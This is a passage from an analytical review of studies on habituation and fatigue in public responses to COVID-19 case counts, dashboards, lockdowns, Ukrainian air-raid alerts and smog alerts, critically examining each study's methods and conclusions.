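In *Digital Information Seeking and Sharing Behavior*, Fatima, Rextin and colleagues (2022) explicitly interpret their results as habituation. They examined Google searches in Pakistan and the messages of a public WhatsApp group whose 53 members had joined to discuss the virus. Searches peaked in the third week of March 2020, around the time of the national lockdown, and had only a weak relationship with daily infections (r = 0.27) or deaths (r = 0.23). The number of messages in the WhatsApp group, which included several doctors, had no relationship with either.

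The group was busy until about May and then went quiet. It revived for a few weeks in mid-June, when Pakistan's total passed 100,000 infections. A round number like this makes news, although the danger is hardly different from the day before. During the second wave, members wrote very little except in four short bursts, which were about the government's plan to open schools, a gloomy newspaper article, the news that there would be no second lockdown, and the start of vaccine trials.

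Fatima and colleagues conjecture that daily warnings had habituated the public and that unusual news dishabituated it. Habituation is plausible, but dishabituation is doubtful because the bursts of attention were short and concerned new subjects, not the ordinary daily figures.

The researchers acknowledge that they have not established what caused what, and 53 educated people who chose to join a group about COVID-19 are a poor sample of the country. At least one decline in their search data also has a simpler explanation. Searches for "sanitizer" rose sharply when the first patient was detected and fell soon afterwards, when private businesses had begun to supply it and people no longer had to search for it online.

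Google Trends, Google's public tool for search data, also exaggerates the loss of interest. It scores each day from 0 to 100 relative to the busiest day of the chosen period, instead of giving the number of searches. Any month after the panic of March 2020 looks almost empty on that scale, even if people were still searching far more often than they would for an ordinary illness. People who have bookmarked a dashboard can check it every day without appearing in the search data.

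### The language of posts about death

Counts of posts and searches are a poor measure of how people felt. Dyer and Kolic studied the wording of about 19 million tweets about the virus from 3.7 million accounts in 12 countries, posted between March and June 2020. They used a program that counts how many words in a text belong to categories such as anxiety, anger or death, and compared the results with the usual rates on Twitter.

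Emotional words were most common in mid to late March, after the WHO had declared a pandemic and while most Western countries were bringing in restrictions. They then declined, while words about death became more common. In English, the language also became more analytical. Dyer and Kolic interpret this as psychophysical numbing, with people feeling less as deaths increased.

They tested this by recording which words occurred together. If people were going numb, words about death should appear with emotional words less often when the daily toll was higher. In nine of the 12 countries, this separation followed deaths more closely than it did in randomised versions of the data, though only slightly in some of them. It hardly followed deaths at all in Argentina, India and Spain. The program can also misclassify words whose meaning depends on context. It counts "positive" as an emotional word,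 but in 2020 it usually described a test result, and "care" often referred to intensive care.

Dyer and Kolic then fitted the logarithmic law, the power law and a straight line to the frequency of words about death. The logarithm fitted best in seven countries, the straight line in three and the power law in two. The average errors were close, at 14.9% of the range of the data for the logarithm, 15.1% for the power law and 16.0% for the line. Under the logarithmic law, daily deaths explained 78% of the variation in Mexico, 15% in Nigeria and none in Spain, where unrelated events had set off two bursts of talk about death.

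These curves describe talk of death, which rose with the toll, so they don't explain the decline in emotional words. Dyer and Kolic found similar downward trends in every country, although infections had passed their peak in some by June. This suggests that rising daily deaths alone don't explain the decline, since emotional words should then have recovered in those countries. Habituation could explain a decline that continues regardless of the toll, but so could the fading of the initial shock or relief that hospitals were coping.

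Twitter users were still capable of strong feeling. In the United States, emotional words surged again at the end of May, after the murder of George Floyd, even though the researchers had selected only tweets that mentioned the virus. The data also include automated and institutional accounts, whose calm wording may reflect editorial rules rather than anyone's mood.

### Dashboards that closed

Attention can also decline because there is less to look at. Clarkson counted losses among American trackers, and there were similar losses elsewhere. For *The Disappearance of COVID-19 Data Dashboards*, Laituri, Kalra and Yang (2025) took 193 dashboards from around the world, mostly official ones, from a list that a research team had kept up to date until February 2021. They checked each dashboard between September 2023 and June 2024, searching for a replacement when a link failed, and could no longer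 open 66% of them. This figure understates how many had stopped updating, because a page can still open years after its last update, like the Johns Hopkins map, which has been frozen since March 2023.

Laituri and colleagues attribute the disappearances to weariness with reporting, distrust of COVID-19 policies, misinformation, and doubts about the science. These reasons are their interpretation, because they inspected websites but did not question the people who ran them. In Governing's *Cities Turn Off Health Dashboards as COVID Crisis Fades*, Louisville's chief of civic innovation, Grace Simrall, gave more practical reasons: funding was drying up, and the city's figures no longer matched the CDC's. Louisville was by then tracking the virus through its sewage. Baltimore's chief data officer, Justin Elszasz, described such dashboards as largely "defunct, or not being used, or both".

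His remark does not show which came first, since a city might close a page that nobody visits, or residents might stop visiting a page that the city has neglected. Neither he nor Laituri and colleagues give traffic figures that would settle it. Most of the falls in attention described here took place in the spring and summer of 2020, when publishers were still opening dashboards, so closures cannot have caused them. For 2022 and later, a drop in views may mean only that the page had been taken down.

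## Records of movement: how behaviour followed case counts and alerts

People who have stopped checking the case map may still cancel dinner when infections rise, perhaps because they heard the figures on the evening news. Phone-location data show these changes in movement whether or not people looked at a dashboard. Several of the largest studies use Google's Community Mobility Reports, which measured visits to shops, workplaces, stations and parks by phone users who had turned on Location History. Google compared each day with the median for the same weekday between 3 January and 6 February 2020, so a figure of −20 for a Tuesday means 20% fewer visits than on a typical Tuesday before the pandemic.

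Movement data record what people did, which depends on money, employers and rules as well as on worry. Studies of how movement changed with case counts come closest to showing how people respond to a dashboard. In studies of movement after an order or alert, researchers have the advantage of knowing exactly when the message went out.

### Six waves in Japan

Fukui followed all 47 Japanese prefectures for 850 days, from 22 February 2020 to 20 June 2022. Japan is a useful case because its government could only ask people to stay indoors, even during a state of emergency. Movement there therefore reflects people's own decisions more than it would in a country where police enforced a lockdown.

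The analysis starts from Google's figure for retail and recreation, which leaves out food shops and pharmacies. Fukui compares each day with the same weekday a week earlier. If visits in Osaka were 30% below normal last Tuesday and 40% below normal this Tuesday, the change is −10 percentage points. For daily new cases, Fukui applies a function that behaves like a logarithm but also works for days with zero cases, then takes the change from a week earlier, which is roughly the weekly growth rate. Japanese news reported the epidemic in much the same way. On 13 August 2021 the broadcaster NHK announced that Tokyo had 5,773 new cases, 1,258 more than on the previous Friday.

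In outline, the equation is

ΔV = −b × ΔC + other influences

where ΔV is the weekly change in visits in percentage points, ΔC is the weekly change in the logarithm of cases, and b is the strength of the response. Fukui estimates a separate b for the rising half and the falling half of each of six waves. The calculation runs seven times, with case figures between one and seven days old, because prefectures announced their figures in the evening and people could act on them only from the next day. The other influences include weather, holidays, vaccination, emergency declarations, and cases in the prefectures that people travelled to. There are also seven unnamed factors that affected the whole country at once, some prefectures more than others. News of a variant abroad, for instance, might worry people in Tokyo, with its international airports, more than people in the countryside.

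Fukui's equation implies that a doubling of cases in a week cut visits by up to about 0.76 percentage points in the first wave. Fukui writes that a 1% weekly rise cut them by up to 1.09 points, but ΔC in the equation goes up by one when cases multiply by about 2.7, so the 1.09 points correspond to a 2.7-fold rise. A 1% rise cut visits by up to about 0.01 points. The figure Fukui gives for a 1% rise can't be right, because doubling a number takes about 70 successive rises of 1%, so a week in which cases doubled would have removed about 76 points, or three quarters of normal visits. The error doesn't affect comparisons between waves, because every wave has the same unit.

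The corrected effect is small, probably in part because the seven national factors absorb much of what people all over Japan did together, including any shared alarm at the national total. The remaining effect is mainly the extra reaction of people in Osaka to Osaka's own count.

The table gives the largest response that Fukui found for each wave, with emergency declarations alongside.

| Wave | Main variant | Fall in visits as cases rose | Share of first wave | Rise in visits as cases fell | Weekly fall in visits during an emergency |
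|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Early strains | 1.09 | 100% | 0.48 | 3.48 |
| Second | Early strains | 0.71 | 65% | 0.39 | None declared |
| Third | Early strains | 0.29 | 27% | Negligible | 0.27 |
| Fourth | Alpha | 0.50 | 46% | 0.46 | 1.21 |
| Fifth | Delta | 0.38 | 35% | Not significant | 0.56 |
| Sixth | Omicron | 0.42 | 39% | 0.65 | None declared |

By the third wave, in the winter of 2020, the same proportional rise in cases drew about a quarter of the response it had drawn in the spring. Fukui attributes this decline to habituation, and the response's later recovery to new variants that made the news unfamiliar again.

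The evidence for the decline is stronger than the evidence for the recovery in the fourth wave. When Fukui adds the number of cases to the equation, not just its growth, the response to that number falls from 1.16 in the first wave to 0.62 in the second and 0.27 in the third. The decline also appears in the time people spent at home, but the recovery does not, as the response there was no larger in the fourth wave than in the third. The standard errors, which indicate how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value, are 0.08 for the third wave and 0.06 for the fourth, so the gap of 0.21 between the two is only about twice its standard error. For the fifth and sixth waves the standard error is 0.16, and the true response in either could have been well below the third wave's or close to the second's. Each figure is also the largest of seven estimates, and choosing the largest tends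 to overstate the response most in the waves with the noisiest data.

### What else changed between the waves

The Japanese decline between spring and winter 2020 came before the country's mass vaccination programme, so the candidate explanations are habituation, fatigue, and what people had learned about the virus since spring. Vaccines did matter later. Fukui finds that visits rose faster in weeks when more people received their second dose, as rational updating would predict.

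In the sixth wave, people went out more readily as cases fell than in any earlier wave, and more readily than they stayed in as cases rose. If they had stopped noticing the daily figures, they should have responded as little to falling cases as to rising ones. Some people were still following the numbers, or something that moved with them, such as the tone of the news. Fukui suggests that after more dangerous variants people quickly resumed going out once the milder Omicron began to subside, and adds that this could in a sense also be a sign of habituation. That would be true if habituation means any loss of fear, rather than only loss caused by repetition.

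Severity doesn't explain the pattern either. Japan had more severe cases in the fourth wave than in the third, and more again in the fifth, when Delta was dominant. In the sixth, the Omicron wave, the number fell back to about the third wave's level, although Omicron spread faster than any earlier variant. If people had been adjusting precisely to the danger, they should have reacted most strongly to Delta and much less to Omicron. The estimated reactions to the two are almost the same, but the errors are too wide to show whether they really differed.

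People may also have had less travel left to cut. Someone who began working from home in April 2020 could not cut their commute again when cases rose in August. Ishii, Hayakawa and Chikaraishi (2022), in *Sustaining self-restraint until the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic in Tokyo*, studied the lasting level of travel in and around the capital rather than weekly changes. They used hourly estimates from the phone company NTT docomo of how many people were in each of 940 squares, 500 metres wide, from October 2019 to September 2021. They compared these estimates with the buildings in each square to get a rough idea of why people were travelling. For example, if fewer people than before travelled to squares full of restaurants late at night, people were eating and drinking out less.

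Travel for almost every purpose stayed below normal until the fifth wave, whether or not a state of emergency was in force, but the reactions to individual waves shrank. In the third and fourth waves, people cut their travel sharply at the peak and then went straight back to their previous level, which was still well below normal. Ishii and colleagues suggest remote work, delivery services and new social norms as reasons travel stayed low, and mention fatigue as a possible reason for the quick rebounds.

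Both Japanese results can be true. A couple in Tokyo might give up their weekly restaurant meal for eighteen months and stop changing their plans as the count rose and fell from week to week. Fukui's equation uses only weekly changes, so it would classify them as unresponsive. By the standard of calibrated concern, they would have failed to adjust to the waves, but they would have been more careful throughout than their weekly reactions suggest.

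### Responses to orders

In Japan, responses to case counts, which leave readers to decide what to do, followed a different course from responses to orders, which tell them. The first state of emergency was associated with a weekly fall in visits of 3.48 points, the second with 0.27, the third with 1.21 and the fourth with 0.56. The third response was more than four times the size of the second, which steady habituation would not produce. Fukui attributes the pattern to the government's requests, which were very strong the first time, milder the second, somewhat stricter the third and milder again the fourth.

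Two earlier analyses, by Kurita and Katafuchi and by Okamoto, concluded that the Japanese declarations had less effect with repetition. Fukui attributes the disagreement to differences in method, including how the studies account for national factors and travel between prefectures. The uneven sequence is also less certain than it looks, because the standard errors are large (1.37 for the first declaration and 0.51 for the third). Since the equation measures weekly change, the figure for an emergency is the average weekly fall over its whole duration. If people cut their outings in the first week and then kept them low for two months, a longer emergency would get a smaller figure for the same behaviour.

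Lockdowns in other countries were compulsory, and movement recovered while they were still in force. Joshi and Musalem (2021), in *Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month*, examined the first lockdown in each of 93 countries, using Google's data on workplace visits. In the median country, visits were 36% below normal when the lockdown began and about 18 points lower two weeks later. They then rose by about three points a week. Four weeks after the lowest point, the median country had lost 30.1% of the reduction.

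At that rate the whole effect would disappear after 112.1 days, but this figure comes from extending each country's trend line, in many cases past the end of the lockdown. Joshi and Musalem also report that all the impact had gone by day 52, when visits were back to 35% below normal. The two dates differ because they use different baselines. By day 52, visits had returned to their level on the first day of lockdown, when many people were already staying at home, whereas day 112 is when they would return to the average of the two weeks before lockdown.

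Joshi and Musalem describe the rebound as fatigue, but they make no causal claim and do not account for the number of infections. People may have returned to work because cases were falling. Many of these lockdowns also ran through Easter, when offices close anyway, and the analysis corrects for weekdays but not for public holidays. This may have made the lowest point look lower and the recovery steeper. Countries with a bigger initial fall had a bigger rebound (r = 0.25), which Joshi and Musalem interpret as stronger fatigue. Some of that correlation would appear without any fatigue, because a country whose lowest week was unusually low by chance will usually have a higher figure a month later.

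A first lockdown is a single order that stays in force, so it cannot show how people respond to repeated restrictions. *The fading impact of lockdowns* (Smyth, 2022) compared successive rounds of restrictions in 125 countries between March 2020 and February 2021. When governments were tightening the rules between March and June 2020, non-essential travel averaged about 42% below normal. Between November and February it averaged about 24% below normal, although the median strictness score had fallen only from about 70 out of 100 to about 65. Travel also followed the rules less closely, as restrictions could account for 87% of its variation in the first four months, 39% in the next four and 43% in the last four.

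The second measure shows how predictably people moved, not how much. If half a country obeyed as strictly as ever while the other half stopped, the link would weaken even though many people had not changed. Smyth says that the data do not identify the cause, and cites researchers who argue that people lacked money and practical support more than motivation. Fukui cites Petherick and colleagues, who found a similar gradual decline in distancing across 124 countries during 2020.

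### Thirty days of "freshness"

Tang, Tang and Luo (2025), in *How regulatory orders and public fear affect vehicle mobility under COVID-19*, used 4.3 billion records from number-plate cameras in Mianyang, a city in Sichuan, China, to date the loss of interest. They used traffic from 2018 and 2019 to predict how many vehicles the cameras would have recorded without a pandemic. The actual number was 29.66% below the prediction between 21 January and 13 April 2020, about 5% below in the following weeks, and about 4% below from late May to August, when China had new local outbreaks.

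They then explained the loss largely by one combined quantity:

(confirmed cases in Sichuan × attention on social media × strictness of the rules) ÷ days since the outbreak began

Tang and colleagues measured attention by the number of pandemic topics among the top trending searches on two Chinese platforms, Weibo and Douyin. They estimated how much each factor added to the loss on each day and concluded that people's "freshness" towards the virus, their readiness to follow the news and respond to policy, lasted around 30 days. The effect of attention peaked after about ten days and then dropped quickly.

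Much of this decay comes from the formula, which divides by the number of days since the outbreak. The same cases, attention and rules therefore count for a sixth as much on day 60 as on day 10, however drivers behaved. The formula also multiplies attention by cases, so even without the division, attention would have little effect once Sichuan had few cases. The curve would look the same whether residents of Mianyang drove to work in April because the outbreak was under control or because they had tired of the subject.

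Tang and colleagues tried many other formulas before settling on this one, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. The formula accounts for about 79% of the variation in the first period, when traffic collapsed and recovered, but only 13% in the next and 1% in the last. They suspect that the later traffic losses were mostly random changes in travel. The 30-day figure therefore describes one city's first outbreak and is a weak basis for estimating how long a case count holds people's attention elsewhere.

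### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Wartime alerts have clearer timing than anything in the pandemic data. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the Ukrainian government and private developers built a phone app that sounds a loud alarm when an air attack threatens the user's region and a second signal when the threat ends. The same alerts went out on social media and through ordinary sirens. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) matched 3,256 of these alerts, from mid-March to September 2022, with location signals from 17 million phones and other mobile devices, about 60% of all such devices in the country.

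The researchers measured how far the devices moved in each minute from ten minutes before an alert to thirty minutes after. Movement hardly changed before the alert and rose sharply just after it, as people hurried to shelter. This is strong evidence that the alerts caused the rise, because nothing else is likely to have started in the same minute. The response was large in March and April and again in May and June, but much smaller between July and September.

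People might have been moving less after alerts because they had found better ways to stay safe. A family that ran to a metro station in March could have made a shelter in its cellar by July. The researchers therefore looked at altitude, which many phones record. In the early weeks, devices moved downwards after an alert, as they would if people were going underground, but in the later months they hardly did.

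People can also shelter at home by keeping at least two walls between themselves and the street. To test whether more people were doing this, Van Dijcke and colleagues looked separately at devices that stayed at least 100 metres from home throughout and devices that were already moving. The owners of both groups of devices could not have been sheltering at home, yet their response weakened by almost the same amount. The authorities had also been publicising the two-wall rule since 16 March, so people are unlikely to have discovered it only in the summer.

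The researchers next tested whether false alarms explained the declining response, since people in a district where most alerts came to nothing could reasonably take the next one less seriously. They split the alerts by how often recent ones in the same place had been false, using windows of 3, 7 and 14 days. The response declined about as much where alerts had been reliable as where they had not.

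Finally, Van Dijcke and colleagues compared places by time spent under alert in the previous 21 days. In March and April this made little difference. Later on, people who had recently spent longer under alert responded less than others did in the same period of the war. The researchers conclude that alert fatigue, which they equate with "normalization to risk", was the main cause of the decline. In their discussion, though, they describe the extra decline among the more exposed as marginal. Long exposure may therefore explain only part of the decline, which also happened where exposure was short.

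To estimate the effect of the decline on casualties, the researchers measured how strongly movement after an alert was associated with fewer casualties in the early months, then applied that relationship to the whole period. They estimated that the alerts prevented 1,269 to 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35% to 45% of those recorded. If people had kept responding as they did at the start, another 8% to 15% of the casualties in the later months could have been avoided. These estimates rely on the assumptions that moving caused the lower casualties and that it protected people as well in August as in April.

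Around important dates such as Victory Day and Independence Day, the government sent nationwide warnings based on what it considered highly credible intelligence about Russian plans. When a local alert came on one of these days, the response was nearly twice as large as usual according to the study's introduction, and about 50% larger according to its detailed results. Most of these days fell when responses were otherwise declining, so people who had begun to ignore the siren could evidently still react to it.

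This looks like dishabituation but may not be, because the comparison covers only the special days and doesn't show whether people also responded more to the ordinary alerts that followed. The warnings also contained real information that an attack was more likely, so a woman who stayed at her desk through forty alerts and went to the basement on Independence Day may have been responding sensibly to the risk in both cases.

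The response also weakened with distance from the fighting, and within the same alert region it was about half as large 275 kilometres from the front line as right beside it. Van Dijcke and colleagues argue that the actual chance of a bombing should vary little within a region, and infer that people react more when the danger feels closer. By the last period, the response near the front had declined too.

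### Smog alerts on successive days

*Days of haze* (Graff Zivin and Neidell, 2009) found a much faster decline than the one in Ukraine, which took months. When authorities in Southern California issued smog alerts on two consecutive days, people cut back on outdoor leisure on the first day, but this response had largely disappeared by the second.

The second smog alert was as official as the first, and people had learned little overnight about the harm smog does. Graff Zivin and Neidell attribute the weaker response to the second alert to the difficulty of postponing plans. A father who has promised his children a day out on Saturday can move it to Sunday. If there is another alert on Sunday, he must disappoint them, wait a week or go anyway, and each further postponement is harder than the one before.

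A response that almost disappears at the second alert is closer to pandemic fatigue than to habituation, because the precaution has become harder to keep up while the warning may be just as alarming. People would rarely habituate almost completely after one repetition. A better test would compare the first alert of a season with the tenth, with enough days between them for people to catch up on the outings they had missed. If the tenth drew a weaker response although nobody had a postponed trip waiting, the burden of postponing trips would not be enough to explain the decline.

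### How well these comparisons isolate repetition

An ideal study would compare people who face the same danger, know the same things, give up as much to be cautious, and differ only in how often they have received the message. None of the movement studies does this. The lockdown and vehicle studies are the furthest from it because they track responses over time, while infections, rules, people's finances and their knowledge also change.

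Fukui's study has the advantage of measuring the response to the case numbers themselves, in the same way, through six waves. But the waves came months apart, so comparing the first with the third also compares a spring when nobody knew how deadly the virus was with a winter when people knew much more. The study also gives only one estimate per wave, which can't show how the response changed within a wave. As the table of predictions shows, habituation should ease when the figures stop for a while, so the response should be stronger at the start of a wave that follows a long lull than at the end of the wave before. Separate estimates for the early and late weeks of each wave could have tested this.

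The Ukrainian study comes closest, because it compares people in the same months of the same war who had spent more or less time under alert. It also rules out two sensible reasons for a weaker response, which few pandemic studies do. But it measures exposure by how long alerts lasted, so one ten-hour alert counts the same as ten one-hour alerts, even though the ten shorter ones interrupted people more often. Ten hours in a cellar are tiring either way, so a split by duration is better suited to detecting fatigue than habituation.

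The test for false alarms also does not rule out that people responded less because they had lowered their estimate of the risk. The decline was similar in places with more and fewer false alerts, but an alert covers a whole district or region, and even a genuine attack usually misses any given street. After four months, a resident might reasonably have concluded that the risk to her personally during a correct alert was too small to justify an hour in the shelter. People in every district could have learned this at the same time, so comparing districts would not reveal it.

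No study here recorded whether a particular person had seen a particular message. Ukrainians had downloaded the app about 5.3 million times by September 2022, fewer than a third of the number of devices in the study, and other people relied on sirens, Telegram or their neighbours. In Japan, people could get the daily count from television, newspapers, websites or colleagues. Exposure in these studies therefore means living where the message was available, whether a person had heard it 200 times or never paid attention. If the least attentive people moved around most, differences between places would reveal little about how repetition affects individuals.

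### From alerts to dashboards

The Ukrainian results on push alerts are a poor guide to how fast people lose interest in a dashboard. People who have grown used to a siren still hear the next one, so a government can change the message and win back their attention, as Ukraine's special warnings may have done. Someone who has lost interest in a dashboard stops opening it, and won't see a new warning there unless a newspaper or a friend passes it on. Her response to the figures might recover after a few weeks away from them, but nothing on the page would prompt her to return.

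An air alert also requires people to take shelter immediately, and doing so several times a week wears them out. Looking at a case count takes a few seconds. If the response to alerts in Ukraine weakened mostly because taking shelter was a burden, a dashboard that requires no action should lose readers more slowly. If it weakened because people heard the same signal over and over, a dashboard might lose readers faster, because a chart is a much weaker stimulus than a siren. But a case count, unlike a siren, changes daily, which gives readers a reason to come back.

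The Japanese evidence falls between the two. Dashboards published the case counts, but most people probably saw them on the news, which reaches anyone who has the television on. Fukui's ratios therefore measure the response to case counts from all channels combined. A rise in the count affected people's movements much less after ten months than at the start, but the ratios don't show how much of that decline was due to the dashboards.

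China's air-quality programme is nearer to a dashboard. In 2013 and 2014 the government began publishing live pollution readings, city by city, for people to look up. According to the summary in VoxChina, residents changed their online searches and daily shopping when pollution was high, and the programme also affected demand for housing. The researchers estimated the health benefit at no less than 130 billion yuan a year, at least ten times the combined cost of the programme and the steps people took to avoid bad air. Cities joined at different times, so those that had not yet joined provide a comparison. This is good evidence that people will act on information they have to look up themselves. The summary covers the effect of starting to publish the readings. A test of habituation would need to compare how people responded to a smoggy day in a city's first month of readings with how they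 responded to an equally smoggy day a few years later.

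## Surveys and interviews on worry and pandemic fatigue

Phone-location data can show that a woman has started eating in restaurants again, but not whether she has stopped worrying about the virus, is tired of eating at home, or has concluded that the danger is smaller than she thought. To find out, researchers have to ask her. They collected hundreds of thousands of answers during the pandemic, but they mostly asked whether people followed the rules, because governments were arguing about how long the public would tolerate them. Far fewer questions were about the daily figures.

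### The dispute over fatigue

England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, raised the idea of fatigue on 9 March 2020, two weeks before the UK's first lockdown. According to Making Science Public's *Lockdown fatigue* (2021), he feared that people would comply less over time, and commentators at first wrongly credited the idea to behavioural scientists. By 16 March, 681 British behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence. Harvey (2020) writes in *Behavioral Fatigue* that the government released none and that the concept's origin remains a mystery.

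Reicher and Drury (2021), in *Pandemic fatigue?*, list three occasions in 2020 when the idea of pandemic fatigue served as a reason for weaker rules. It was a reason to delay the spring lockdown, then in October to put off the "circuit breaker", a short lockdown that the government's scientific advisers had called for in September, and in December to relax the rules for Christmas. Gootjes, de Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, cite an estimate that such decisions led to substantial numbers of additional deaths. WHO Europe, meanwhile, was advising governments on how to restore the public's motivation.

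In November 2020, Michie, West and Harvey argued in *The concept of "fatigue" in tackling covid-19* that British surveys showed no sign of fatigue, whether defined as tiredness, a reduced ability to carry on, or distress at being stuck in unpleasant circumstances. The share of people who mostly followed the rules had stayed high since March. The share who followed them completely had fallen at first, partly because trust dropped when the government defended an adviser who had broken the rules, but had hardly changed since July. Only about a fifth of people with symptoms isolated, but that share had been low from the start, so growing weariness couldn't explain it. Michie and colleagues pointed to work, family and money instead.

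Reicher and Drury added that in the first lockdown the poorest people were six times more likely than the richest to leave home, though equally motivated to stay in. They reported that in New York, where the city offered money, hotel rooms, food and pet care, as many as 95% of people isolated when asked to. That figure rests partly on a personal communication from one of the mayor's advisers. They attributed the public's belief that rule-breaking was common to news coverage, which reports house parties but not evenings spent at home watching television.

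Michie, West, Reicher and Drury all sat on the group that advised the government about behaviour, so they knew the advice at first hand. But they had reason to distance themselves from an idea wrongly credited to their profession. Their surveys could also miss a gradual loss of caution. Reicher and Drury's figure of 90% or more covers people who follow the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time. Someone who saw nobody in April and had one friend round every week by October could count as following the rules in both months.

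Worry is a more relevant measure than compliance for judging the effect of case counts. Michie and colleagues reported that concern about COVID-19 peaked in March and April 2020, fell, and then held steady. They took the steadiness as evidence against fatigue, which should have kept reducing concern. But habituation would also produce a fall that levels off, as would relief that the first wave had passed. When infections rose again in the autumn, people reported more stress about COVID-19 but no more concern, so these surveys don't establish which explanation is right.

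### Less distancing, more masks

Petherick and colleagues ran the broadest test. They combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries, collected between April and November 2020, with phone-location data from 124 countries up to December. They used the first 30 days after each government required closures or similar restrictions as that country's baseline, then estimated how far behaviour had moved from it beyond what changes in the strictness of the rules would predict. The table gives survey answers in points on a five-point scale and phone data in percentage points.

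| Behaviour | Change by days 150–180 | Change by the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (survey) | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out (survey) | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask (survey) | +0.73 | +0.99 |
| Time spent at home (phones) | −6.8 | −6.0 |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues (phones) | +19.3 | +15.6 |

The last period is days 210 to 240 for the surveys and days 240 to 270 for the phone data. Distancing declined for about half a year, then recovered 15% to 19% of the loss. Petherick and colleagues also controlled for temperature, the national trend in deaths and Google searches for "COVID". With these controls, the decline was about a fifth smaller and the recovery was 5% to 13% of the loss. Controlling for searches is a doubtful choice when studying habituation, since searching less may be a sign of it.

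People had not stopped responding to the pandemic altogether. They wore masks increasingly often, beyond what tighter mask rules would predict, in the same months in which they went back to seeing friends. Habituation should weaken easy and demanding precautions together, whereas pandemic fatigue should weaken the demanding ones even if worry holds. In *Flagging vs. rising adherence*, Petherick argues that the contrast "adds weight to the fatigue argument", because people responding mainly to the risk of disease would have stepped up or relaxed all their precautions at once. The same reasoning casts some doubt on Fukui's reading of the Japanese mobility results as habituation, because staying away from shops and restaurants is a demanding precaution.

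Despite this contrast, people may have become less worried. Some countries were short of masks in the spring, so part of the early rise in mask wearing reflects supply. Petherick compares wearing a mask to wearing a seat belt, which drivers fasten without thinking about crashes. She and her colleagues call mask wearing "habituating", meaning that people get used to it. People who are used to masks don't need much fear to put one on, so they could be indifferent to the case count and still wear one every day. They might also reasonably feel safer in a crowded shop with a mask than they did without one in April, and so go out more.

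People with chronic illnesses were more careful than others from the start, and the survey estimates imply that they also kept more of their caution. The gap between the two groups widened by 0.11 points after three to four months and by 0.19 after six to seven. Rational updating would predict this, because the virus was more dangerous to them. Habituation could also produce it, because people habituate more slowly to stimuli that frighten them more.

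Dutch researchers tested a stricter definition of fatigue, a gradual fall in support for every measure. De Wit, de Ridder and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*, surveyed 54,010 people in 12 rounds from April 2020 to May 2021 and found no such decline. Average support for every measure stayed above 3 on a five-point scale, and support for limits on social life fell most among younger and better-educated people. Gootjes and colleagues followed 20,475 members of the same cohort from December 2020 to March 2022. Support for most measures fell until September 2021, rose in November as the epidemic worsened and the rules tightened, and then fell again.

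The November rise suggests that people could still respond to a worsening epidemic after 20 months. However, they may have been responding to government rules rather than to figures. Gootjes and colleagues cite research in which people judged the health risk by how strict the rules were. Someone in Utrecht, for example, could have learned that the epidemic had worsened when a local café started closing early.

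A fall in support for every measure is also a demanding test of fatigue, because people who tired only of the more burdensome measures would not meet it. Keeping a distance from others did decline over the whole period, apart from a temporary rise in November 2021. The cohort was unrepresentative. Of the participants Gootjes and colleagues analysed, 5% were under 30, compared with 19% of the population, and 63% had higher education, compared with 34%. People who tire of the pandemic probably also tire of questionnaires about it, so they tend to drop out of long-running panels.

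### Being sick of the news

Lilleholt and colleagues measured tiredness directly with the six statements of their Pandemic Fatigue Scale, in surveys with a total of 34,582 respondents in Denmark and Germany. Three of the statements are about information. Two of these, described earlier, are about being sick of hearing about COVID-19 and changing the subject, and the third is about being tired of discussions of it on television, on the radio and in newspapers. The other three statements are about feeling strained by the rules, being tired of holding back to protect vulnerable people, and losing the spirit to fight the virus.

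Average fatigue rose from October 2020 to March 2021, then fell until September, although in Germany the fall came after a pause. The pattern was similar after adjusting for cases, deaths, the speed of transmission and the strictness of the rules. The fall is easier to explain by the relief of a quieter spring and summer than by how often people had heard about the virus. The news never stopped, so fatigue that depended only on repeated exposure should have kept rising or levelled off.

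Agreeing with the information statements is also different from being habituated. People habituated to COVID-19 news would barely notice it, as people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. Someone who is sick of hearing about COVID-19 is still reacting to it, with irritation rather than the earlier fear. Lilleholt and colleagues write that people normally seek less information as a pandemic goes on, through saturation and habituation, and they use "information fatigue" only for a decline beyond this. Their questionnaire has no statement that would distinguish this fatigue from the ordinary decline.

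Fatigue was more closely linked to avoiding news about the virus than to breaking any rules. Danes who scored one standard deviation higher on fatigue were 0.47 standard deviations lower on keeping themselves informed, and Germans were 0.52 lower. The figures were 0.20 and 0.23 for physical distancing, and 0.10 and 0.17 for masks. Part of the link between fatigue and avoiding news is circular, because half of the fatigue scale measures whether people are tired of hearing about the virus, and people who are tired of it will naturally look up less about it.

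The Danish panel is more useful because it questioned the same people repeatedly. People who were generally more fatigued than others kept themselves much less informed (−0.47). When a person's own fatigue rose above its usual level, the drop in keeping informed was far smaller (−0.06). Most of the link therefore reflects lasting differences between people. For example, someone who was never interested in the news would score high on information fatigue in every round without having lost interest.

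People with pandemic fatigue could still be worried. Those who worried more about consequences such as a recession or the death of a relative were more fatigued, while those who felt the virus was close and frightening were less fatigued. Of the factors studied, low trust in institutions had the strongest link with fatigue. A new chart won't bring back someone who ignores the health ministry's figures because she distrusts the ministry.

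Lilleholt and colleagues ran an online experiment to test whether pandemic fatigue changes what people intend to do, and analysed data from 1,584 US participants. One group wrote a few sentences about things that had discouraged them from taking precautions over the past two weeks, a second wrote about things that had encouraged them, and a third wrote about ordinary events. On a seven-point scale, fatigue then averaged 3.55 in the discouraged group, 3.29 in the ordinary-events group and 3.08 in the encouraged group. Average intentions to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks and stay informed were 5.65, 5.86 and 5.94, in the same order. The discouraged group's intentions were weaker than those of both other groups, but the encouraged group's intentions did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary-events group.

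The experiment is good evidence that discouragement slightly weakens intentions. Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted, although the researchers think this unlikely. The researchers also excluded 245 people who wrote fewer than 100 characters, and some of the weariest people may have been among them. The task changed motivation but not exhaustion, and it took a few minutes, whereas pandemic fatigue builds up over months. The experiment also did not test repetition, because no participant saw a case count more often than any other participant.

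### Worry that nobody asked about

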